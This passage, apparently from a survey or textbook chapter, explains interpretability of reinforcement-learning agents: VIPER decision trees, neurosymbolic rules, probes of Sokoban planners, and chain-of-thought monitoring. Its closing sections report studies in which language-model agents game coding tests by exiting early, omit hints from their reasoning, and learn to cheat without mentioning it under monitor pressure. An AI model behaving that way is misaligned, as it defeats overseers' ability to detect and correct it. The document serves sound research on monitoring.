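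A policy is interpretable in a useful sense if a person can predict its actions, edit it or prove something about it. With this tree, a person can predict that a robot estimating a 2% risk will take the short route. They can make the robot more cautious by lowering the threshold to 1%, without any retraining. They can also prove that the robot never enters the short route when its estimate is above 5.7%, whatever else it observes. Other policies may allow only one or two of these. For example, a computer can check a tree with thousands of tests, but no person could follow it. Even a person who can do all three may not know whether the 2% estimate is correct.

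### Copying a network into a tree

Trees are hard to train directly by trial and error. In cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright, one such method reached only 104.3 of 200 points after 200,000 practice runs. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trained a network first and then copied it into a tree. Their algorithm, VIPER, adapts DAgger:

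1. Let the latest tree control the agent, and record the states it reaches. (In the first round there is no tree yet, so the network acts.)
2. Look up which action the network would take in each of those states.
3. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, then draw a training set in which states with more at stake appear more often.
4. Train a new tree on that set and return to step 1. After the last round, keep the tree that performed best.

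Step 3 is the new part. The weight of a state $s$ is

$$w(s) = V^{*}(s) - \min_a Q^{*}(s,a),$$

where $V^{*}(s)$ is the return the network expects from following its own policy and the second term is the value of its worst action. For the delivery robot, the weight is 3 at the junction and 63 at the top of the staircase, where walking on would mean a fall. If the robot visits both places equally often, the staircase appears 21 times as often in the training set, and a small tree will tend to get the stairs right first. To win Atari Pong by the maximum 21 points, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (tests and final actions), while plain DAgger needed 7,967.

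Bastani and colleagues also constructed a task that shows why agreement with the teacher is a poor target. An imitator that copies the teacher in every state but one earns nothing, while another that disagrees almost everywhere earns within one point of the teacher's total. Weighting disagreements by the reward they lose, instead of counting them, ranks the second imitator higher. They proved a better performance guarantee for the weighted version than for DAgger, but the proof requires convexity, which tree training lacks, so VIPER is a heuristic for trees.

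For a network that always takes its highest-valued action, $w(s)$ is the formula HIGHLIGHTS uses to select clips, and it likewise gives little weight to states whose danger the network underestimates. A small tree might therefore leave out the flawed robot's choice at the icy junction, and an operator who read the tree would not learn how the network behaves there.

VIPER remains popular, and *MAVIPER* (2022) extends it to several agents. But VIPER's trees are larger than their performance requires, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that they also perform badly when a tree can't approximate the network well.

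### What a proof covers

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because computers can check them. In one test, they used a simplified Pong in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen must keep a ball in play against three walls. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in trials of 250 steps.

A decision tree divides all possible situations into regions and takes one fixed action in each. In Pong, the ball also moves in straight lines between bounces, so linear formulas can describe everything that happens when a tree controls the paddle. Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there. They used Z3, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, to search the formulas for a start that leads to a miss. If no such start exists, the ball returns to the upper half every time and the tree never loses.

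Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. This failure had not appeared in the test games. The original network did not fail from that start, so the error came from copying the network into a tree, although Bastani and colleagues could not rule out other errors in the network. They found the region where the tree chose a clearly bad action and added a test at the top of the tree to override it. Z3 then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also solved the problem. Each check took under five seconds.

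This is the best example of how a readable policy can help an operator. The search predicted a failure before it happened, a person located its cause in the policy, and a small edit removed it. This required exact equations for the game. No such equations were available for the real Atari Pong, so only *robustness* could be proved, meaning how far the inputs can shift before the action changes. The proof took under three seconds per state for the tree. For a network, an established tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

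The cart-pole proof was even narrower. A tree with a single test scored the full 200 points, and Z3 proved that it keeps the pole up, but only for the first ten steps and under a linear approximation of the physics. When Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that a controller brings the pole to rest, they found that neither the network nor its tree did so. Both had perfect scores because the reward only required the pole not to fall. They had to train another tree from a different teacher to get this property.

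### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

VIPER's tree for Atari Pong took as input the position and velocity of the ball and the movements of the player's own paddle, not the pixels on the screen. For most tasks, something must first turn pixels into quantities like these. A *neurosymbolic policy* typically uses a neural network to do this, then chooses an action with logical rules, a tree or a program.

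*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduces agents called SCoBots. They have a *concept bottleneck*, which lets the screen affect the action only through quantities that people have defined. An object detector lists each object's type, position, size and colour. Fixed formulas calculate relations between objects, such as the distance between them. A small network learns from reward to choose actions using these numbers, and VIPER turns the network into a decision tree.

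In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down and tries to get the ball past the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues followed the tree's path to one decision and found that the decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and little on the ball. They then found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a slight delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the paddle's height and the ball's was 0.996. The opponent's paddle may even be a more reliable guide to the ball's position than the ball itself, because the game draws the ball with a flicker.

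To test whether agents depended on this shortcut, the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Both the SCoBots and ordinary deep networks that worked from the screen, all trained on the normal game, fell to the level of random play. Saliency maps of the deep networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles. This was compatible with the shortcut, but it also looked like a sensible basis for playing Pong, so the maps gave no reason to suspect a problem.

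This argument has a gap, because the deep networks were not the agent the tree described, and they might have failed simply because a screen without an opponent was unfamiliar. That objection applies less to a second altered game, in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. Delfosse and colleagues cite the results from both versions. The experiments made the hypothesis drawn from the tree credible for the deep networks as well.

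Deleting the opponent from the list of objects and retraining produced agents that could play with the opponent visible or hidden. In the normal game they averaged 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 before the change and 16.4 for the deep network, so the shortcut had brought no measurable benefit.

Other corrections took more than one attempt, because the effects of a reward were hard to foresee even when readable concepts made it easy to write. In a skiing game, Delfosse and colleagues used the distances to the two flags of a gate to define an extra reward for passing between them. The agent learned to stop between the flags, so they added a reward for speed, which solved the problem.

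VIPER's Pong tree could not have used this shortcut, because its inputs left out the opponent. Its teacher, a deep Q-network that worked from the whole screen, may have used it. If so, the tree and the network won every point for different reasons, and an operator who read the tree would not have learned that the network depended on the opponent.

### Programs and logical rules

Policies can also be written as short programs, an approach Verma and co-authors proposed in 2018. A person writes a *sketch*, a grammar that defines which programs are allowed, and a trained network guides the search for a good one, as Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues explain in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (2023). For the delivery robot, the sketch might allow programs like "if this measurement is above this number, take this route", and the search would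 choose the measurement, number and route. The sketch keeps the search manageable but excludes any policy its author didn't think to allow. Bastani and colleagues note that networks outperformed these early programs even on cart-pole.

Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues' own system, NUDGE, learns weighted logical rules. One of their test games is GetOut, in which the player must fetch a key, take it to a door and avoid an enemy. A rule for moving right reads, in words:

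*Go right if the agent does not have the key and the key is to the right of the agent.*

On each frame, NUDGE starts from a list of objects and their positions. For every possible fact, such as "the key is to the right of the agent", a function turns the positions into a truth value between 0 and 1. Suppose this fact has a value of 0.9 and the agent certainly has no key. The rule then supports moving right with a strength of about 0.9, before its learned weight is applied. When several rules support the same action, the action's score is roughly the strength of the strongest one. NUDGE then converts the scores of all the actions into probabilities.

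Because every step is differentiable, the rule weights can be trained from reward in the same way as a network's weights. NUDGE finds the rules themselves by search. It starts with very general rules, adds one condition at a time, and keeps the rules that best match a trained network's choices.

The agent's behavior depends on the weights as well as the readable rules. When Delfosse and colleagues kept the same rules but set every weight to 1, the average return in Loot, a game about opening chests with matching keys, fell from 5.66 to 0.51, close to the 0.57 earned by random play. An operator who read the rules and ignored the weights could therefore be badly wrong about what the agent would do.

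Editing the rules worked well in another game, where the agent controls a fish that must eat a smaller fish and avoid a bigger one. In a variant, colour determines which fish is safe to eat. Replacing "is bigger" with "has the same colour" in the rules gave a return of 3.26 without retraining, while an ordinary network, which could not be edited this way, scored −0.37.

Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, took another approach and designed a network that can turn into rules after training. Its inputs $x_i$ range from −1 (false) to 1 (true), and each unit calculates

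$$\hat y = \tanh\Bigl(\sum_i w_i x_i + \beta\Bigr), \qquad \beta = \delta\Bigl(\max_i |w_i| - \sum_i |w_i|\Bigr).$$

With $\delta = 1$, the unit behaves like "and". Suppose it has three inputs, each with a weight of 6, so that $\beta = 6 - 18 = -12$. If all three are true, the sum is $18 - 12 = 6$ and the output is $\tanh(6)$, which is almost exactly 1. If one is false, the sum is $6 - 12 = -6$ and the output is almost −1. With $\delta = -1$, the same unit behaves like "or". A layer of "and" units followed by a layer of "or" units can express any rule of the form "do this if A and B, or if C and not D".

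After training, the method deletes connections that the behaviour doesn't depend on, rounds the remaining weights to −6, 0 or 6, and writes out the result as rules. In a short corridor where the controls are reversed at position 1, the rules were to go left at position 1 and right everywhere else. When the agent could see only the walls and not its position, no fixed choice would work, and the rules included probabilities. With no wall on either side, the agent was to go left with probability 0.581 and right with 0.419.

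Rules can also be converted back into a network. Baugh and colleagues trained agents to go through three doors to a goal, then changed the task so that the agent had to operate a switch at the goal instead of stepping onto it. An ordinary network failed without retraining. Baugh and colleagues edited the rules by hand and loaded them back into the agent's network, and the agent finished in the fewest possible steps.

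### Letting a network take over

Rules suit choices like which ladder to climb better than split-second reactions. BlendRL therefore runs a logical policy and a neural policy side by side and mixes their action probabilities:

$$\pi = \beta\,\pi_{\text{neural}} + (1-\beta)\,\pi_{\text{logic}}$$

The weight $\beta$ changes with the situation, and readable rules can set it. In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to rescue her joey while monkeys throw coconuts. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) gives the mixing rules for this game. The network takes over when a monkey or coconut is close, and the logical policy takes over when nothing is nearby.

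This is a reasonable way to play, but it limits what the rules can explain. Suppose the delivery robot's rules give the long route a probability of 0.95, its network gives that route 0.1, and $\beta$ is 0.8. The overall probability is $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.95 = 0.27$, so the robot will usually take the short route although its rules strongly favour the long one. The operator could see from $\beta$ that the network was mostly in control. But in Kangaroo the network is in control whenever there is danger, which is when an operator most needs an explanation.

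BlendRL also needs people to define each concept in the rules. This is difficult because "left of" means different things in different games. A kangaroo is usefully left of a ladder only if both are on the same platform. A skier needs to know which side of a gate they are on before they reach it. Shindo and colleagues' system, GRAIL, learns these definitions. A small network takes the relative position of two objects and returns a truth value. It learns from the game's reward and from a rough definition that a language model writes as code. The rough definition's influence can fade during training.

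Shindo and colleagues first tested GRAIL on simplified games without enemies, with the neural policy switched off:

| Source of the concepts | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 1,045 | 453 |
| Language model's draft, unchanged (GPT-4o) | 1,112 | 783 |
| Language model's draft, unchanged (Claude 4 Sonnet) | 910 | 559 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o's draft | 3,540 | 874 |
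| GRAIL with Claude 4 Sonnet's draft | 3,625 | 981 |
| Written by experts | 3,683 | 983 |

GRAIL nearly matched the experts' concepts in both games. The definitions improved as they moved away from the language model's drafts, so some learning from the game would probably still help even if newer models wrote better drafts.

Results in the full games were mixed. GRAIL achieved the highest Kangaroo score, 8,155, but reached the joey only 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 for BlendRL with expert concepts. In Seaquest, a submarine game in which the player rescues divers, BlendRL scored highest with 4,706 but never rescued all six divers, which GRAIL did about once per game.

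### Rules that choose between skills

*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) presents NEXUS, which trains a separate neural network for each skill and uses a short program, the *meta-policy*, to choose a skill rather than an individual action at every step. In Seaquest, the program selects surfacing if oxygen is low or all divers are on board. Otherwise it selects fighting if an enemy is close, rescuing a diver if one is available, and fighting if none of these conditions holds.

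NEXUS's policy has four rules with four conditions in total. NUDGE's policy for the same game has 16 rules with 46 conditions, because it must specify every movement. Emunds and colleagues estimate that following a decision takes about 3 checks with NEXUS and 24 with NUDGE.

These counts exclude the networks that carry out the skills. An operator can tell from the program why the submarine is fighting, but not why it moved left into a torpedo. Each skill still has a readable reward function that shows what it was trained to achieve. A language model drafted the skills, their rewards and the Seaquest program from the game's manual, and the researchers then corrected details such as thresholds and the order of the rules.

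In a more flexible version, the rules only decide which skills are allowed, and a network picks one of them. This makes the program much less useful for prediction. The Seaquest agent used its rescue skill in only about 30% of the steps in which the rules allowed it. When Emunds and colleagues replaced the network's choice with a random one among the allowed skills, performance fell noticeably, so much of the important decision-making was in the network, which people can't read.

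### When readable policies mislead

The most obvious problem is size. Emunds and colleagues print a Pong tree from SCoBots with about 30 tests, some of which compare the ball's horizontal position with the opponent's vertical one. At several points, both answers to a test lead to the same action. Anyone could follow one path through this tree, as Delfosse and colleagues did when they found the shortcut. Summarising the whole tree would be much harder, and VIPER's perfect Pong tree is even larger, with 769 nodes. A small number of rules does not show that people understand a policy either, and Emunds and colleagues leave a user study for future work.

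The facts that enter the rules can also be wrong. If the delivery robot's camera misses a puddle, the robot may correctly apply the rule "dry floor, short route" and fall. A proof about the rules would still hold, because it only covers what the rules do with the facts they receive. Most of the game experiments avoided this problem by reading object positions from the game's memory or supplying them directly. When Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues simulated a detector that missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, agents learned about as well as they did without these errors in every game except Kangaroo. But those agents used networks to choose actions, so the test doesn't show how well trees would work with the same errors. Emunds and colleagues added similar noise only after training, and every method lost a lot of its score in Seaquest. Training with the noise largely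 prevented this loss.

Separating perception from decisions can make faults easier to locate. If a robot displays "floor dry" beside a visible puddle, the operator knows that the error is in its perception, not its rule. With a single network, the operator couldn't distinguish this mistake from any other bad turn. The separation helps only when someone can check the displayed fact, which an operator who can't see the corridor can't do.

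Rules can also mislead when a concept's name doesn't match what the agent learned. GRAIL sometimes learned a version of "left of the ladder" that was also true near a ladder on another platform. Its version of "on the ladder" favoured the top platform, probably because reaching the top earned so much reward. These agents could still achieve reasonable scores, and their rules looked sensible, but a person who relied on the concepts' names would have made wrong predictions. Shindo and colleagues found the errors by plotting where each concept was true. An operator could repeat this check for a concept with two inputs but not for one with fifty.

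Hand-written concepts avoid this but limit what the policy can learn. If nobody defined "icy", no rule can use it, and the robot will treat an icy ledge like a dry one. Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues acknowledge that NUDGE can match a network only if its vocabulary is rich enough. GRAIL learns what its concepts mean, but people or language models still supply the list of concepts and the rules that use them. Neural DNF-MT can invent its own concepts, but this produces rules such as "turn right if $a_5$ and $a_8$", and each invented concept then needs a definition in terms of what the agent observes.

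Converting a network into rules can change its behaviour. Rounding weights of 0.76 and 4.33 both to 6 makes a minor consideration as important as a major one. In one of Baugh and colleagues' door-opening agents, this made the rules recommend two actions at once. The rules worked perfectly for 25 of the 26 agents that had learned the task. They did less well in blackjack, where the share of games won fell from 42.2% to 40.8% and the share of situations in which the agent disagreed with a reference strategy rose from 20% to 28%. If the network still chooses the actions, the rules are only a surrogate, and some predictions based on them will be wrong.

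### Whether readability costs performance

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black-box ones. Her argument is much easier to accept if interpretable policies perform as well. Bastani and colleagues argue that they might, because earlier work on copying networks into simpler models suggested that networks often do better because they are easier to train, not because simpler models can't represent the solution. If so, people can train a network to find a good policy and then copy that policy into a decision tree.

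The scores support this for some tasks but not others. The last five rows come from Emunds and colleagues, who compared several methods with the same networks.

| Readable or partly readable policy | Task | Its score | Ordinary network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER tree, 769 nodes | Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| VIPER tree, 9,757 nodes | Simulated running | 4,014 | 4,189 |
| Neural DNF-MT rules | Blackjack, games won | 40.8% | 42.8% |
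| SCoBots, before human corrections | Kangaroo | 2,777 | 790 |
| NUDGE | Seaquest | 47 | 1,361 |
| NUDGE | Kangaroo | 1,522 | 950 |
| BlendRL (rules and a network) | Seaquest | 2,139 | 1,361 |
| NEXUS (rules that choose neural skills) | Seaquest | 2,229 | 1,361 |
| NEXUS (rules that choose neural skills) | Kangaroo | 1,030 | 950 |

Several of the wins are less impressive than they look. The network that scored 790 in Kangaroo played a recent version of the game that sometimes repeats the player's last action. The same training method scored 13,297 on an older version, and Delfosse and colleagues report no SCoBots score on that version. Results also vary between laboratories. BlendRL scored 4,706 in Seaquest in Shindo and colleagues' experiments but 2,139 in Emunds and colleagues', where its score varied so much between training runs that its lead over the ordinary network is uncertain.

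Score is also not always the right measure. NEXUS rescued an average of 12.4 divers per game in Seaquest, compared with 4.8 for the ordinary network with the higher score. An operator who wants divers rescued would prefer NEXUS.

Readable policies often need human work to perform well. Someone has to define the objects, concepts and candidate rules, and these definitions contain knowledge about the game that a network has to learn by itself. Emunds and colleagues describe a trade-off between readable high-level goals, manual labour and performance. Comparisons between readable policies and networks therefore partly reflect this human advice. Language models now make the advice easier to produce, but it still needs checking.

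VIPER's Pong trees show more directly how size affects performance, because only their size changes. A tree with 31 nodes could at best win as many points as it lost. One with 127 nodes won by 20 points, but it took 769 nodes to win by the full 21. A person might manage to study the 127-node tree, which would be nearly as good for most purposes. But the extra 642 nodes must cover the situations in which the smaller tree still loses a point, so an operator interested in rare failures would need to read the larger tree.

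## Reading an agent's internal states and written reasoning

Few working agents have a policy small enough to read as rules. An operator can still look for evidence in the agent's network and, if the agent is a language model, in what it writes before it acts.

A network's *activations* are the numbers it calculates while processing an input. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change at every step. Activations are good evidence of why an agent acted because they are part of the calculation that produces the action, but they have no labels showing what they represent. A language-model agent's *chain of thought* is the text it writes before acting or answering. Anyone can read this text, but it may omit or misstate what led to the action because the model also does calculations that never appear in it.

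### Training a probe

An engineer wants to know whether the delivery robot's network registers that a floor is wet. One layer of the network produces 32 numbers at each step, which form a list $g$. The engineer records $g$ on several thousand visits to junctions, and someone notes each time whether the floor was wet. A *linear probe* is a list of 32 weights, $w$, that turns the activations into a score:

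$$w^\top g = w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2 + \dots + w_{32}\, g_{32}$$

Training adjusts $w$, but not the robot's own network, until the score is high on wet floors and low on dry ones. The engineer then tests the probe on visits it was not trained on.

If the probe is right 95% of the time, the activations contain information about wetness, but the robot may not use it. For example, the parcel's address passes through the same network, and a probe might recover the street name from the activations even though the robot takes the same route whatever the address. A large enough probe could also learn to recognise puddles itself if the activations are little more than a copy of the camera image. Researchers guard against this by keeping probes small and by training a comparison probe on the raw input. If the comparison probe does equally well, the test gives no evidence that the network has computed anything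 about wet floors.

Finding out whether the robot uses the information takes an *intervention*. The engineer changes the activations on a dry floor so that the probe's answer becomes "wet", and watches which route the robot takes. The simplest change is to add $w$ to the activations, which raises the score by a fixed amount:

$$w^\top (g + w) = w^\top g + \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Because the probe's score is therefore certain to rise, we can learn about the robot only from its behaviour. If the robot now takes the long route, this direction in its activations affects its choice. If it still takes the short one, it may not use the information, or it may use it in a form that the probe missed.

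Even a successful intervention doesn't prove that the engineer has labeled the direction correctly. In the earlier example, the robot responded to the glare of ceiling lamps on wet tiles. If glare and moisture always occurred together in the engineer's records, the probe might have learned the direction for glare. Adding that direction would send the robot the long way, and the engineer would wrongly conclude that the robot avoids wet floors. To tell the two apart, the engineer would need records of dry floors with glare and wet floors in the dark.

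### Plans inside a Sokoban player

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented use of probes and interventions on a reinforcement learning agent. The agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and the level may become unsolvable.

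The agent was *model-free*, meaning its designers gave it no explicit model for predicting the results of its actions. Agents with this design, called DRC, still play Sokoban very well, and they solve more levels when they have to wait before their first move. This behaviour could come from planning or from a large collection of learned rules of thumb. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms plans and evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and those plans influence its actions. If the agent plans, an explanation such as "it pushed the box left to reach the far target" can be literally true.

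The network has three layers, and each one stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, the layers update these numbers three times, in rounds called *ticks*. Since the network's memory has the same layout as the board, Bush and colleagues could probe it square by square. They looked for two concepts:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square

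Each concept gives a square one of five values, the four directions or "never". The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label the squares only after a run had ended. A probe that gets these labels right is predicting the agent's future behaviour from its current activations.

Each probe had only 160 weights, 32 for each of the five values. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 runs and tested them on 1,000 others. The agent never visits many of the squares, so a probe that always predicted "never" could be right most of the time. The researchers therefore used macro F1, the unweighted average of a separate score for each of the five values. Each value's score combines the share of the probe's predictions of that value that were correct with the share of that value's true cases that the probe identified. A probe that always predicted "never"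 would score zero on the four directions and so at most 0.2 overall.

Probes that used the agent's activations did far better than probes that used the raw board. Adding the surrounding squares to a probe's input greatly improved the board probes but hardly helped the activation probes. The network's activations at each square therefore already combined the information about what would happen there.

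When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' answers as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though some paths had a gap. To see how these paths formed, they made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved over those ticks. Nothing on the board had moved, so the improvement must have come from calculation inside the network. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, with several growing at once.

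The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker. It comes mostly from individual levels in which the arrows first showed a short route that could not work and then changed to a longer one, or in which two boxes swapped targets. These cases suggest that the agent evaluates plans, but the researchers chose them as illustrations.

### Making the agent follow another plan

For the interventions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route to the same solution. The agent normally took the short one. They designed 25 levels in which the agent could walk along either of two paths and 25 in which it could push a box along either of two paths, then rotated and reflected them to get 200 of each kind. While the agent played, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long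 one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of a similar size.

| What the intervention redirected | Layer | Success with the probe's vectors | Success with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's path | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| The agent's path | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| The agent's path | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
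| A box's path | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| A box's path | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| A box's path | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked nearly a third of the time in most rows of the table, and their success varied greatly from one set to the next. Arbitrary changes to the short route's squares can evidently be enough to make the agent avoid that route. The box result in the first layer is therefore fairly weak evidence that the agent uses what the probe found, but the box result in the third layer is hard to explain otherwise.

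The plan also changed in places that nobody had edited. In Bush and colleagues' example of the agent's own path, the intervention specified a direction only at the start of the long route, but the arrows decoded four steps later followed that route. They also tested copies of the agent saved during training, which began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the point when the probes could decode their plans reliably.

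Together, these results are strong evidence that this agent plans. An operator who could see the arrows might notice a box heading for a corner before the agent pushed it there. But the researchers had to guess which concepts to look for, and guessing is easy in Sokoban because it has a small grid, no chance events and no hidden information. Someone probing the delivery robot would have no such grid to start from, and a failed probe might only mean that they had tried the wrong concept. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in one other type of network and one other game, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

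### How the network extends and abandons a route

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They found a plan representation that affects the agent's behaviour and predicts its actions about 50 steps in advance. They also found that the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, a behaviour encouraged by training because it gives the network extra computation steps to work on its plan. An operator who saw only the agent's movements might well stop it for wandering while it was still planning.

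A probe can show that a network contains a plan, but not which weights produce it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of this mechanism. Some of the numbers the network stores for each square belong to *path channels*, each of which corresponds to a direction. For instance, a high value at a square in the "right" channel means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right.

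The network updates these channels with *kernels*, small grids of weights that combine the values of neighbouring squares. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the kernels encode how each action changes a position. If a box is due to move right from one square, the kernel extends the plan to the next square on the right. Other kernels extend plans backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same kernels pass back along the route, erasing its last few steps so that the network can switch to another route.

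This result supplies a mechanism by which the agent drops a bad plan, which Bush and colleagues could only illustrate. It also shows that a "model-free" agent can learn part of a model of its environment. Explanation methods from planning research need such a model. However, the result only partially describes one network that plays one game.

### The cheese and the corner

An earlier study used similar interventions on an agent with a goal that its designers hadn't intended. They had trained a network to find a piece of cheese in a maze, but during training the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the corner anyway. (How agents come to learn the wrong goal is a subject of its own.)

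In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), researchers recorded the network's activations in the same maze with and without the cheese. Subtracting the difference from the network's activations as the agent moved made it ignore the cheese. This difference vector worked in another maze only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. A second vector, made by comparing a maze before and after opening a path to its top-right square, strengthened the agent's attraction to that corner. The network responded to both the cheese and the corner, and the researchers could adjust the two influences separately. Watching the agent in the training mazes could not have distinguished these influences, because both led the same way.

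### Reasoning written before an action

A language model can also direct the delivery robot. Before sending a command, the model might write that the long route is closed for cleaning, so it will take the short one. The operator can then check whether the long route is really closed and stop the robot before it reaches the ledge. An operator who only watched the robot move would not know which route it was taking until it turned.

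Written reasoning can be useful without fully describing the model's calculation, as long as it mentions the part that would worry the operator. For this reason, OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* focuses on *monitorability* instead of full faithfulness. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines the term broadly in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

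In the best-known demonstration, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*) used reinforcement learning to train a language-model agent on programming tasks, rewarding it for passing tests. The agent learned to pass some tests without solving the task, for example by making the program exit before the tests could fail. A second language model, GPT-4o, caught 60% of cases of this cheating when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs, and 95% when it also saw the chain of thought. GPT-4o was the weaker model, so a monitor doesn't have to be as capable as the agent it watches.

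A monitor could catch every case by raising an alarm every time. *Monitoring Monitorability* therefore multiplies the share of bad cases that the monitor flags (the true positive rate) by the share of good cases that it leaves alone (the true negative rate):

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

A monitor that always raises an alarm scores $1 \times 0 = 0$, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25. Suppose, for illustration, that both of Baker and colleagues' monitors had left 90% of honest runs alone. The monitor that read the reasoning would then have scored 0.86, and the other 0.54.

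### Influences the model does not mention

Tests by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, were much less encouraging. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

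A further experiment used reinforcement learning to reward a model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to choose these answers on more than 99% of the questions, but in most of the test environments its reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. A person reading that reasoning would usually have seen an argument for the wrong answer without learning that the answer came from the hint.

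Differences between the tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of a monitor that catches 95% of cheating. A model following a hint only has to copy the answer, whereas cheating on a programming task can take several steps, which the model may have to write down to keep track of them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that longer reasoning was easier to monitor, which fits this explanation. If this explanation is right, operators should expect written reasoning to reveal more about complicated plans than about small biases.

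A reader raised a good objection to this in *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, a forum discussion of Baker and colleagues' work. Making a program exit early is simple enough for a model to do without any reasoning, so the cheating may not have depended on the text. On this view, the monitor did well because the model happened to write about what it was doing, and an operator could rely on that habit only as long as training didn't change it.

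Training can change an agent's written reasoning. When Baker and colleagues penalised an agent for reasoning that a monitor flagged, strong pressure led it to keep cheating without writing about it. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes a similar finding from Google's Gemini 4 Argon safety card. Google analysed a small training run, separate from its production models, in which the reward depended partly on the chain of thought. The share of the model's cheating that its reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. Over the same run, solutions with signs of cheating became 26% more common, while words related to cheating became 61% less common. In a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the reasoning, the model wrote about cheating about as often throughout, which suggests that the pressure on the text caused the change.

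If training has rewarded an agent for written reasoning that looks harmless, such reasoning is weaker evidence that the agent will behave well. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring written reasoning alongside other safety methods. It warns that this monitoring may be fragile and urges developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

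### Models that need to write less

By late 2026, concern had widened beyond training on the reasoning text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, measured how well models can solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how well they can alter their reasoning text on request, for instance by leaving out a certain word. The second ability is called *controllability*. Either ability could make written reasoning less useful.

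Solving problems without written reasoning improved as the underlying models got better at predicting text. The usual measure of this is *perplexity*. If a model reads $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each actual token $x_i$ a probability based on the ones before it, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

A model that gave every actual token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, and one that gave each a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4. Developers work hard to lower perplexity because doing so makes models more capable in general. The finding is troubling because this ordinary progress also makes a model's reasoning less informative, even if nobody trains the model to hide anything.

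Some changes to network design also helped models solve problems without writing. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a forum post by draganover (2026), collects further evidence that perplexity and this ability are linked. It gives looped transformers as an example of such a design and mentions a report that GPT-6 Astra is one. A looped transformer passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly, rather like the Sokoban agent, which improved its plans for 15 ticks without moving or writing.

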